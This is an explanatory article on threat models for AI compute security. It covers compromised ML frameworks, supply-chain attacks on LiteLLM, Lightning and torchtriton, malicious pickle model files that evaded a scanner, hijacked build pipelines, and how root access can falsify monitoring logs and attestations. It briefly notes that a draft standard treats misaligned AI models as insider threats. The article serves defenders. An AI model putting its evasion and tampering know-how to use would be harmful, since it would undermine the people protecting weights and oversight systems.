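# Threat models for AI compute security: compromised machine-learning frameworks and root access to data-centre hardware

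## The AI computing stack and how a threat model divides it into trusted and untrusted parts

AI compute security protects the servers on which developers train and run AI models, including their specialised chips and software, as well as the networks and buildings around them. The most valuable thing on these machines is usually a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model costs far more than using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited a reported 78 million dollars for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for generating about 750 words with a trained model. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and any restrictions or monitoring the developer had placed on the model.

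Developers defend these machines with access controls, encryption, monitoring and signed software. Most of those defences run on the machines they protect, so they rely on some part of the machine being uncompromised. An attacker can undermine them from above by compromising the ML framework (the software library, such as PyTorch, in which developers define, train and run models). An attacker can also undermine them from below by gaining root access (full administrative control of a server's operating system) or by compromising the firmware or hardware underneath. Which defences still work depends largely on where in the machine they sit.

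### One job from top to bottom

A training job starts with user code, typically a Python script in which an engineer defines the model, points to the data and sets how often to save the weights. An inference job, which uses finished weights to answer requests, starts with a serving program such as vLLM. Either program can read anything its user account can, which usually includes the weights, the data and any access keys the job needs.

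User code contains little of the mathematics and instead calls the ML framework, which loads into the same process. Code within a process is not isolated, so the framework can read and alter anything the user code can. PyTorch's *Security Policy* tells users to treat models themselves as programs, because running an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code.

AI software does most of its arithmetic on GPUs (graphics processing units), which it uses through libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN and through CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface. The word "kernel" has two meanings here. A GPU kernel is a piece of code that runs on the GPU, for instance one that multiplies two matrices. The operating-system kernel is the core of the operating system, which runs on the server's main processor and controls which memory and devices each program may use. A GPU kernel has very little authority.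 *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) places it at the lowest of the GPU's privilege levels, confined to a range of memory addresses that the driver has set up.

The driver is the software that operates the GPU on behalf of other programs. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes the two parts of Nvidia's driver. A proprietary part runs with the user's privileges and translates CUDA calls into hardware commands. The other part, the kernel driver, runs inside the operating-system kernel and handles requests that need kernel privileges, such as mapping memory. To save time, the proprietary part writes its commands straight to the GPU and then signals through a register called the doorbell, so routine work never passes through the operating-system kernel.

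The kernel can still intercept this work, because a program can reach the doorbell only through a mapping that the kernel driver creates. Yan and colleagues altered the driver where it creates this mapping. Their version paused the program each time it rang the doorbell and copied out the complete commands, without any change to Nvidia's closed code. They did this to study performance, but anyone able to replace the kernel driver can intercept commands in the same way.

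The kernel driver also builds the page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations on the GPU and so stop programs from accessing each other's data. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any party with powers equivalent to the kernel driver's as privileged, such as one that can access all GPU memory or issue control commands.

Operators often package a job as a container, which bundles a program with its libraries. The operating-system kernel keeps containers on the same server separate, but they all share that kernel. A virtual machine is a stronger partition with its own kernel. It runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones. In both cases, the layer below maintains the partition and can access what is inside it. Someone with root access to the host, meaning the server that the GPUs plug into, with its processor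 and operating system, can read the containers' files and memory, replace the driver and edit the logs. Someone who controls the hypervisor can do much the same to the virtual machines, unless special hardware prevents it.

Firmware is low-level software stored in a device that starts before the operating system and runs beneath it. A server has firmware in its motherboard, network cards, drives and GPUs. It also contains a second, smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators remotely switch the server on and off, watch its console and install firmware or a new operating system. The BMC keeps working when the main operating system is down, and reinstalling that operating system usually leaves both the BMC and the firmware unchanged.

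The GPU has layers of its own. An embedded processor, the GSP, runs trusted firmware and manages the chip's resources, and a memory-management unit enforces the page tables. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's security features, gives the order in which the parts join the chain of checks at start-up: an external security chip if there is one, then a processor called the FSP, then the GSP, then an engine called SEC2. The host's kernel driver unpacks the GSP's firmware from files that come with the driver and organises the loading, but the chain of checks starts from the FSP, on the GPU. The lowest layer is the silicon, which the buyer has no ordinary means of inspecting.

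The network runs alongside the whole stack, because large jobs are spread over many servers that exchange intermediate results. PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted, include no authorisation and execute any workload they receive. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the PyTorch user. The maintainers do not class this as a vulnerability, because they intend the features for internal communication only. vLLM uses these features to connect servers, and its documentation includes the same warning. Both projects therefore document an assumption that the network is trusted, since the features depend entirely on it for protection.

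Attacks can spread beyond the layer where they start. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) sketches one that begins at the top of the stack, with a malicious prompt that triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes rapid, repeated access to memory next to the model's weights, which disturbs the memory chips and flips bits in the weights.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes the attack that a system's defences are supposed to withstand. It states what the defences protect, what the attacker already has, and what the defender assumes is honest.

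Secrecy of the weights gets the most attention. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, copying or mimicry of the weights, and treats integrity and availability as important but out of scope. Integrity means that training and outputs are as the developer intended, without tampering. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that attackers who once sought access and data now also target integrity, aiming to make AI systems slower, less accurate or prone to false alarms. It relies on examples and proofs of concept, which are better evidence that such attacks are possible than that attackers' aims are changing.

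Another asset is control over what the computers run. An intruder may want to use the chips and have no interest in the model. A regulator may want to know that a data centre's owner is not running a forbidden job, in which case the owner is the suspected attacker. These assets are worth distinguishing because a measure can protect one and leave another exposed. For example, a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth might keep terabytes of weights inside a building but not stop an attacker inside from corrupting the training run.

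Banerjee and colleagues divide an attacker's access into four levels. With remote software access, an attacker can only send requests, as any customer can. Privileged software access covers root, control of the hypervisor and control of firmware. Digital hardware access typically means running a workload on shared hardware and reading traces such as performance counters, and physical access means having possession of the machine. The scheme is workable, but its second level combines kinds of access that differ greatly in practice. For example, wiping the server and reinstalling the operating system will usually remove an attacker who has only root, but not one who controls the firmware.

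The trusted computing base is the part of the stack that a threat model assumes will behave correctly, and that must do so for a given security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means depended upon, whether or not the component deserves trust. What belongs in the base varies with the guarantee. If a cloud company promises that one customer's job cannot read another's GPU memory, that promise depends on the kernel driver, the operating-system kernel, the GPU's firmware and memory-management unit, and the chip. It does not depend on the snooping customer's ML framework, which may be malicious. If a developer reports that a model reached a certain accuracy on a test, that claim depends on all the components listed above, as well as the ML framework and the evaluation script.

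The trusted computing base also includes people and companies. Banerjee and colleagues name the hardware manufacturer, the platform owner, the owners of the model and the data, and the developers of third-party software. The same party can be trusted in one threat model and untrusted in another. A laboratory with its own data centre is its own platform owner, but if it rents GPUs, the platform owner is another company whose staff have root access.

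### Checks and what lies beneath them

Because the layers rest on one another, a check is worth no more than the component that performs it and everything beneath that component.

A training program may log which data it read, how many steps it ran and where it sent the results. An attacker who has altered the program can write anything in that log, so an auditor may see a record of an innocent run. If the operating-system kernel instead records every file the program opens and every connection it makes, a compromised framework cannot falsify those entries without root access. Root access lets an attacker edit the file or replace the recorder. Signing the log adds little if the signing key is on the same host, because root can use the key. Copying each entry immediately to a second machine preserves the entries from before the break-in, but the attacker controls everything the first machine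 sends afterwards.

Consistent with this reasoning, RAND recommends that defenders against state attackers protect monitoring logs at the hardware level and no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at security-critical points.

Checks high in the stack can still be useful. A scanner that runs on the host is a sensible defence against malicious user code, but it can't protect against someone with root on that host. If the threat model includes such an attacker, the check has to go somewhere else.

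One option is to move the trust boundary down the stack to a root of trust, a hardware component with keys fixed at manufacture, from which checks on all later software start. It verifies the first firmware before letting it run, that firmware verifies the next stage, and so on upwards. Someone outside the machine can check the result through attestation, a signed statement by hardware of what firmware or software it has loaded. As each stage loads, the hardware records its hash, a short number that in practice changes if any bit of the software changes, and signs the record with a key that should never leave the chip. The host only relays the signed record to a verifier on another machine, which checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions before releasing the weights.

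Even a genuine attestation proves fairly little. Approved software with an undiscovered flaw still passes attestation, and if an attacker has extracted the chip's key, a valid signature no longer proves anything about what the chip has loaded.

### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

Attackers differ in resources as well as in position, and much current writing on AI security grades them on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, catalogued 38 ways of attacking model weights, and used the experts' estimates to judge which attackers could carry out each one. It defined five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand one category of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,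 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to research know-how, which can leak through a conversation as easily as through a network.

| Attacker category | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | SL1, likely to thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2, likely to thwart most |
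| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months, up to $1 million | SL3, likely to thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | SL4, likely to thwart most |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | SL5, could plausibly be said to thwart most |

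Each budget covers a single operation and excludes infrastructure the attacker already has, which for a state may be the larger part of the total.

RAND's wording gets more cautious towards the bottom of the table, where the experts also agreed less. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the top two levels, some thought SL3's measures already suffice against everyone, others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and the rest fell in between. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

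The OC scale ranks attackers by their resources and doesn't specify which parts of the machine they control. A disgruntled system administrator in OC3 starts with root access, while a state hacking group in OC4 may start with none and spend a year getting it. A security level alone therefore doesn't determine which checks can still be trusted. RAND also requires independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, but eight layers that all ran on one host's operating system would count as a single layer against an attacker with root access to that host.

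### The SL5 draft standard

Designers have since begun to work towards the top level, SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities that run finished models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also covers training and research. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical track of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre providers. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it begins with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. In 2025 NIST began its own project to write overlays for AI systems.

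The draft describes an attacker equivalent to RAND's OC5, though it does not use that label. This attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, years to work, a budget of up to 1 billion dollars and the support of a state's infrastructure. The attack may come through insiders, the supply chain, physical intrusion, the network, side channels (unintended signals such as electromagnetic emissions) or inputs crafted to subvert an AI system. The draft also classes misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specific to them.

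The draft aims to protect more than RAND did in 2024. It covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the most capable models, of the research and software behind them, and of their inputs and outputs. The two also assume different settings. RAND assumed that frontier models must be available online to customers, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where more of a model's value comes from use inside the company, so a network with no outside connections is at least conceivable.

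The draft also moves the host into the untrusted part of the stack, since it may be compromised. It calls for AI chips that protect the model even if the host is compromised, and adds a physical limit on outgoing data in case the other measures fail. The chips, their makers and the laboratory's own cleared staff remain in the trusted part, and staff must enter the protected areas in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a private company can vet people well enough to withstand an attacker of this kind.

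## How machine-learning frameworks have been compromised

Attackers can get code into an AI system without finding a flaw in the ML framework. Engineers build AI software from packages that other people write, and a malicious package runs with the same permissions as the rest of the program. Attackers have published malicious packages, taken over the machines that build legitimate ones, and hidden code in model files so that it runs when someone loads them.

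### Malicious packages

Python programmers get most of their packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index, a public site where anyone can register a project. The usual installer, pip, downloads the requested package and its dependencies, the other packages it needs. Unless a dependency is pinned to an exact version, a fresh installation normally fetches the newest version. An attacker who can publish under a trusted name can therefore reach thousands of machines within minutes.

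The case closest to PyTorch itself occurred in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds, test versions made each day from the latest code, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the maintainers hosted on their own index. An outsider uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI. Because pip gave PyPI precedence, people who used it to install the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December received the outsider's package. Security researchers call it dependency confusion when an installer that needs a package from one index accepts a package of the same name from another.

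The fake torchtriton collected the machine's name, its environment variables (settings that often include access keys), the user's SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that translate website names into network addresses. According to PyTorch's maintainers, it could upload only files smaller than 99,999 bytes, so it could not have taken the weights of a large model. It also ran only when a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The uploader later denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, but victims have only the uploader's word for this. The maintainers renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

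By 2026 attackers were hijacking packages that people already used. One was LiteLLM, a gateway that programs use to send requests to many companies' AI models. It handles the access keys for all those models, though it isn't an ML framework and usually holds no weights.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March 2026, when the attackers compromised Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build process, and the compromised scanner exposed a token that let its holder publish to PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used this access to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

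According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, credentials for the three largest cloud services, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run in any program using that Python installation, including programs that never used LiteLLM.

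Accounts of the attack's length and reach differ. LiteLLM's developers put the exposure at about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relays a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's staff imposed the quarantine themselves, so their timing is probably the best available. Neither download figure is a count of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times a day.

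Many of those affected had probably not chosen to install LiteLLM but received it as a dependency of another package. The count that Willison relays also includes 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container, were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

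Later estimates of the damage are large but uncertain. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 stolen files. Of these, 118,829 were data dumps from automated build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines, but this may well be too high, since it almost exactly matches the total number of files in the archive.

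FutureSearch, the group that first alerted PyPI, published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The attackers had carelessly left a bug in the malware that made it launch endless copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro credits the discovery to that bug. Without it, the malware might have run for much longer.

Lightning AI's PyTorch Lightning package organises PyTorch training code, so it runs in the same process as the framework and the model. On 30 April 2026 an attacker published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of `lightning`, the main package in the PyTorch Lightning family, which had over 11 million downloads a month. Importing either version was enough to start a hidden program that searched for cloud credentials and for tokens that would let the attacker publish other software.

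In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa compared the malicious releases with earlier ones. Lightning's normal process publishes three packages within seconds of one another, but the attacker published only one. It came from a machine with a different version of Python, and the project's GitHub page had no matching release. Costa inferred that the attacker had bypassed the build system and used valid publishing credentials, though the evidence does not show where those credentials came from. The second malicious version followed within about an hour and removed the first version's debugging messages, which suggests a person rather than an automated worm.

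Some reports say the infected releases were detected after about 18 minutes and were available for about 42 minutes. Lightning AI's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), gives no times, and Costa wrote only that PyPI quarantined the releases within hours. GitLab also files the advisory under `pytorch-lightning`, a related package that Costa found the attacker had not touched. Someone who checks a server only for that package name could therefore miss the infected package.

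The intruder may also have controlled Lightning's GitHub page, where people could report problems. When an outside researcher posted a warning there, an account linked to the project closed the report within about a minute and posted a mocking image.

Similar attacks continued through the year. On 11 May 2026 researchers found malware in version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the package that Python programs use to access Mistral AI's models. The malware was part of a campaign that hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. In November attackers hijacked the Python package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, and published two malicious versions in roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes another credential stealer that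 ran whenever Python started, this time aimed at Microsoft's Azure cloud and the secrets held by GitHub's build service.

### Hijacked build systems

A build system turns source code into the packages that users download. It usually runs automatically and also tests changes that developers propose. An attacker who controls it can add code to the official packages without changing the public source. If the project signs its releases, the altered packages can carry a valid signature.

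Two security researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, showed that PyTorch's build system was open to this kind of attack. Stawinski published their account, *Playing with Fire*, in January 2024. PyTorch tested proposed changes on its own machines, and GitHub's default setting required a maintainer's approval only for a person's first contribution. The researchers submitted a small correction to the documentation, and once the maintainers had accepted it, tests of their later proposals ran without approval. Some of the test machines were reused from one job to the next, so the researchers could leave a program running on a machine and collect the credentials of later jobs.

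Those credentials would have let them alter releases on GitHub and upload files to the cloud storage from which PyTorch distributed its packages. They changed no releases, and in August 2023 they reported the problem to Meta, which started PyTorch. The two outsiders got this far without a leaked password or help from an insider, but their demonstration does not establish whether anyone else had found the same route first.

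In December 2024, criminals used a comparable weakness to attack Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package built on PyTorch. The malicious releases contained a cryptocurrency miner, so the attackers wanted the victims' computing power. PyPI published an analysis of the attack.

The most detailed account of a hijacked build system in AI software also concerns LiteLLM. Its developers had rebuilt their release process after the March attack. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

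*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, someone at the company that develops LiteLLM published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but never revoked it. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account. The token gave control of all the company's code repositories. It also counted as having passed two-factor authentication, so GitHub did not require a second proof of identity before sensitive changes.

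The attacker then ran jobs in the build system to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker first tried to redirect the release process to a malicious repository through an ordinary proposal, but could not get the approvals. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the two-person rule, because the rule was a GitHub setting and the attacker already had full control of the settings.

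The infected package went up at about 11:40 UTC, and the team froze it on PyPI at 13:23. The infected Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the team had to wake the people with access to them. In March the official image had protected its users, but this time it also contained the malware. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a Wiz estimate of about 49,000 downloads.

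This malware stole more than the March version did. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that it also took passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the keys to AI services stored in LiteLLM's database. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that it installed a backdoor as well. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. This fits a known type of fraud in which criminals run AI services at the account holder's expense. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach resulting from the release.

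### Model files that run code

A model file can be as dangerous as a package. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows when it loads the file. These instructions can call any function Python can import, with values from the file. Complicated objects often need a function to set them up, but an attacker who writes the file can instead call one that runs operating-system commands. The commands run during loading, before anyone has used the model, and with all the privileges of the program that opened the file.

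Attackers have tried this on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the site that contained malicious code. One of them gave a remote party control of the machine that loaded it. JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded some of the models. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that had got past the site's scanner. Their creators had compressed the files in an unusual way and deliberately broken the pickle data partway through. The scanner failed on the broken files, but Python follows pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the error. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report. Neither company identified a victim, so the evidence of harm is much weaker here than for packages.

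PyTorch's main protection is a setting called `weights_only`, which loads files with a restricted reader. The reader accepts only what a normal weights file contains, such as arrays of numbers, dictionaries and a short list of approved functions, and rejects anything else unless the user has approved it. The setting became the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. Earlier versions used the full pickle reader unless a program turned the setting on. Programs can still switch it off, and some do to open older files that contain more than weights.

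The restricted reader has had serious flaws of its own. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that, in all versions up to 2.5.1, a crafted file could run code even with `weights_only` on, as security advice recommended. In January 2026 they disclosed another flaw, fixed in version 2.10, that let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch's policy of treating models as programs therefore remains sensible even with `weights_only` on. Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids pickle by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. A safetensors file contains no instructions to run, though a malicious one could still exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

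### PyTorch's own record and the question of state attackers

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a compromised stable release of PyTorch. The torchtriton attack affected only people who installed nightly builds. Lightning and Ultralytics are separate projects that build on PyTorch, and LiteLLM doesn't need PyTorch. Headlines about a "PyTorch" compromise in 2026 generally refer to Lightning.

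An infected copy of Lightning can reach the same weights and data as PyTorch itself. An attacker who wants a particular laboratory's model can therefore target the least protected package the laboratory uses.

In nearly all the known package attacks, the malware stole credentials, though the Ultralytics attackers stole computing time. No public case involves a package that secretly altered a model's training or answers. Criminals have good reason to prefer credentials, which are small, easy to find automatically and quick to use or sell. Model weights are large, and an altered model makes money only for someone with a specific plan for it.

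The known attacks include only those that defenders caught, and most were easy to catch, so they don't show that states have no interest in these methods. The attackers infected everyone who installed the package and sent the stolen data straight out, and in March their malware crashed the machines it ran on. A state could write code that stays inactive except on one laboratory's servers and changes a calculation there without contacting anyone outside. Few of the people who now find malicious packages would have a reason to notice it. None of this is evidence that a state has done this to an ML framework.

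In a similar attack outside AI in 2020, intruders whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence hijacked the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed the infected update, but the intruders went further into only about a hundred companies and nine US government agencies. Nobody discovered the operation until about nine months after the first infected update.

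The criminal cases also show that an attacker can need very little to reach the same position. One unrevoked key gave the LiteLLM attacker control of all the company's repositories for 11 days before the attacker published anything. A more patient intruder could have used that time to make a change small enough to pass for a bug. The stolen credentials are also a risk, because a cloud key from an AI laboratory may open the storage where it keeps its weights, and a criminal can sell that key to a state.

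After the March attack, PyPI's staff advised users to wait before installing new releases, and gave three days as an example. That delay would have protected users from the malicious Lightning and LiteLLM versions, which PyPI or the developers withdrew within hours, but not from an implant that stayed hidden for nine months.

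## Checking software before it runs: signatures, provenance and reproducible builds

Waiting a few days before installing a release only helps if someone else finds the malware in that time. Users can also check the package itself by comparing it with a copy they approved earlier, verifying its publisher's signature, reading a record of its build, or comparing it with a copy that someone else built from the same source. Each check catches some tampering that the previous one misses, but none shows that the source code is free of malicious code.

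### Pinned hashes

With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash as the first. An engineer who has approved a package can record its hash in a lockfile, a list of exact versions, and have the installer reject any file that doesn't match. This check would have blocked the fake torchtriton package for anyone who had recorded the genuine package's hash.

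A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook makes this point about the LiteLLM attack of March 2026. The malicious versions were real uploads to PyPI with valid hashes, so anyone who created a lockfile during the attack could have pinned the malware.

Build systems also need to pin the versions of the tools they install. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the compromised Trivy scanner got into LiteLLM's pipeline in March because a script always installed the newest version without checking its hash.

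Pinning postpones the decision to trust a new release until the next update. The handbook suggests that companies with their own package mirror hold back new releases for seven days, and Willison (2026) notes that pip 26.1 added both lockfiles and such "cooldowns". Holding back updates also delays security fixes. After the October attack, for example, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.106.2. According to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch community's forum, LiteLLM was also about to disclose a separate vulnerability and was already sending the fix to enterprise customers.

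### Signatures

To sign a file, a publisher combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the result. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but it doesn't show who used the key. Unlike a pin, a signature can verify releases the user has never seen before.

Attackers have stolen signing keys. In early 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but malware authors used them because Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates.

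Users also need to know which public key to trust, which is hardest just after a break-in. LiteLLM replaced the key for its container images on 23 October, two days after the malicious release, and later added the new key's fingerprint to its incident post to help users recognise it. In November it switched to "keyless" signing with Sigstore's Cosign tool. The build system proves its identity to a certificate authority, receives a certificate that lasts for minutes, and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but it doesn't protect against a hijacked build system.

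### Build provenance

Provenance, as SLSA defines it, describes who built a package, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that grades how far a user can rely on such a record. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the publisher built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
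| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

At level 3, the platform must isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the key that signs the records. This kind of isolation addresses the weakness that Stawinski and Khan found in PyTorch's reused test machines.

PyPI has accepted a form of provenance called attestations since November 2024. They build on Trusted Publishing, in which a project tells PyPI which automated workflow may upload its packages. The workflow receives a short-lived credential for each upload, so the project no longer needs a permanent token. The attestation ties the file's hash to that workflow's identity. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook argues that Trusted Publishing would have made the token stolen from LiteLLM in March useless for uploading.

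Provenance protects users only if they check it. SLSA's Build track depends on users comparing a package's provenance record with what they expected. When PyPI introduced attestations, pip did not check them during installation. SLSA version 1.0 also did not cover malicious dependencies that a program loads when it runs, and advised users to check each dependency's provenance separately. An AI job with hundreds of dependencies therefore has a gap if even one package lacks provenance.

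### Which checks the October LiteLLM release passed

LiteLLM had followed much of the standard advice by October 2026. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists Trusted Publishing, separate repositories for testing and release, Docker version tags that nobody can change after publication, and signed images "so users can independently verify they came from us".

The attacker used the owner's stolen token to point the release workflow at `Berri-AI/litellm`, a copy of the real `BerriAI/litellm` with an extra hyphen in the name. As Cornelißen observes, the packages' signature and origin looked correct, and in a narrow sense they were, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had released them.

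Trusted Publishing did not help, since the upload came from the expected workflow. The unchangeable Docker tags did not help either, because the attacker published a new version and left the old ones alone. General-purpose tags such as `latest`, which are meant to move, pointed users to the new version. Hashes protected people who had pinned an earlier version, but the malicious files also had valid hashes.

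Provenance could have exposed the attack if the record named the source repository as well as LiteLLM's release workflow. The workflow alone would have matched what users expected, but the repository's name would have contained the extra hyphen, which a program would catch more reliably than a person. SLSA doesn't guarantee that the record names the repository, because even at level 3 a platform only has to make its best effort to list everything a build downloads.

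The release did fail a comparison with the public source. Singh compared every file in the source package with LiteLLM's repository and found an added line in the build settings that made the build tool include a folder called `cook`. The attacker had left the folder out of the source package, but the ready-to-install package contained three extra files from it. Neither the line nor the folder appeared in any public commit. The version label was also wrong, as the code tagged 1.107.0 listed its version as 1.108.0.

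This comparison is hard to automate. Singh found four other files that differed from the public source, but LiteLLM's genuine releases contained the same four edits. A tool that flagged every difference would have flagged those releases too, and users would soon have learned to ignore it. After the March attack, Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* had already warned about packages that do not match their source.

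An outside researcher reported the attack about 26 minutes after publication, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). By then the attacker had deleted the records of the release runs from GitHub. A public signature log would at least have kept an entry that the attacker could not erase with the owner's token.

The malware ran whenever Python started. Because pip is a Python program, a user who ran it to check which version was installed would have launched the malware again. Cornelißen recommends searching for the files without starting Python.

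### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same bytes. Most builds aren't reproducible by default, because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps and folder names, or add files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove these differences one by one. Once they have, several parties can build the package separately and compare hashes, and an attacker has to compromise all of them to avoid a mismatch. An independent build from LiteLLM's public source would not have contained the `cook` files.

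However, if the source code is malicious, independent builders will all reproduce the malicious software. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become a maintainer, then signed and published the source package containing the backdoor. Anyone who built that package in the targeted environment got the same backdoor.

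Outsiders can rebuild only part of an ML framework from source. PyTorch's source is public, but its builds for Nvidia GPUs depend on cuDNN and other libraries whose source Nvidia keeps private. Builders also need Nvidia's proprietary compiler tools to turn PyTorch's own CUDA code into GPU instructions. If those tools inserted malicious code, every builder's output would contain it and the hashes would still match.

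### Thompson's compiler attack

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. Developers usually write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to compile each new version. Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit that loop:

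1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognises the source of the login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source can see the rule.
2. The attacker adds another rule. When the compiler recognises its own source, it inserts both rules into the compiler it is producing.
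3. The attacker compiles the altered source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker removes both rules from the source. When anyone compiles the clean source with the official compiler, it puts both rules back.

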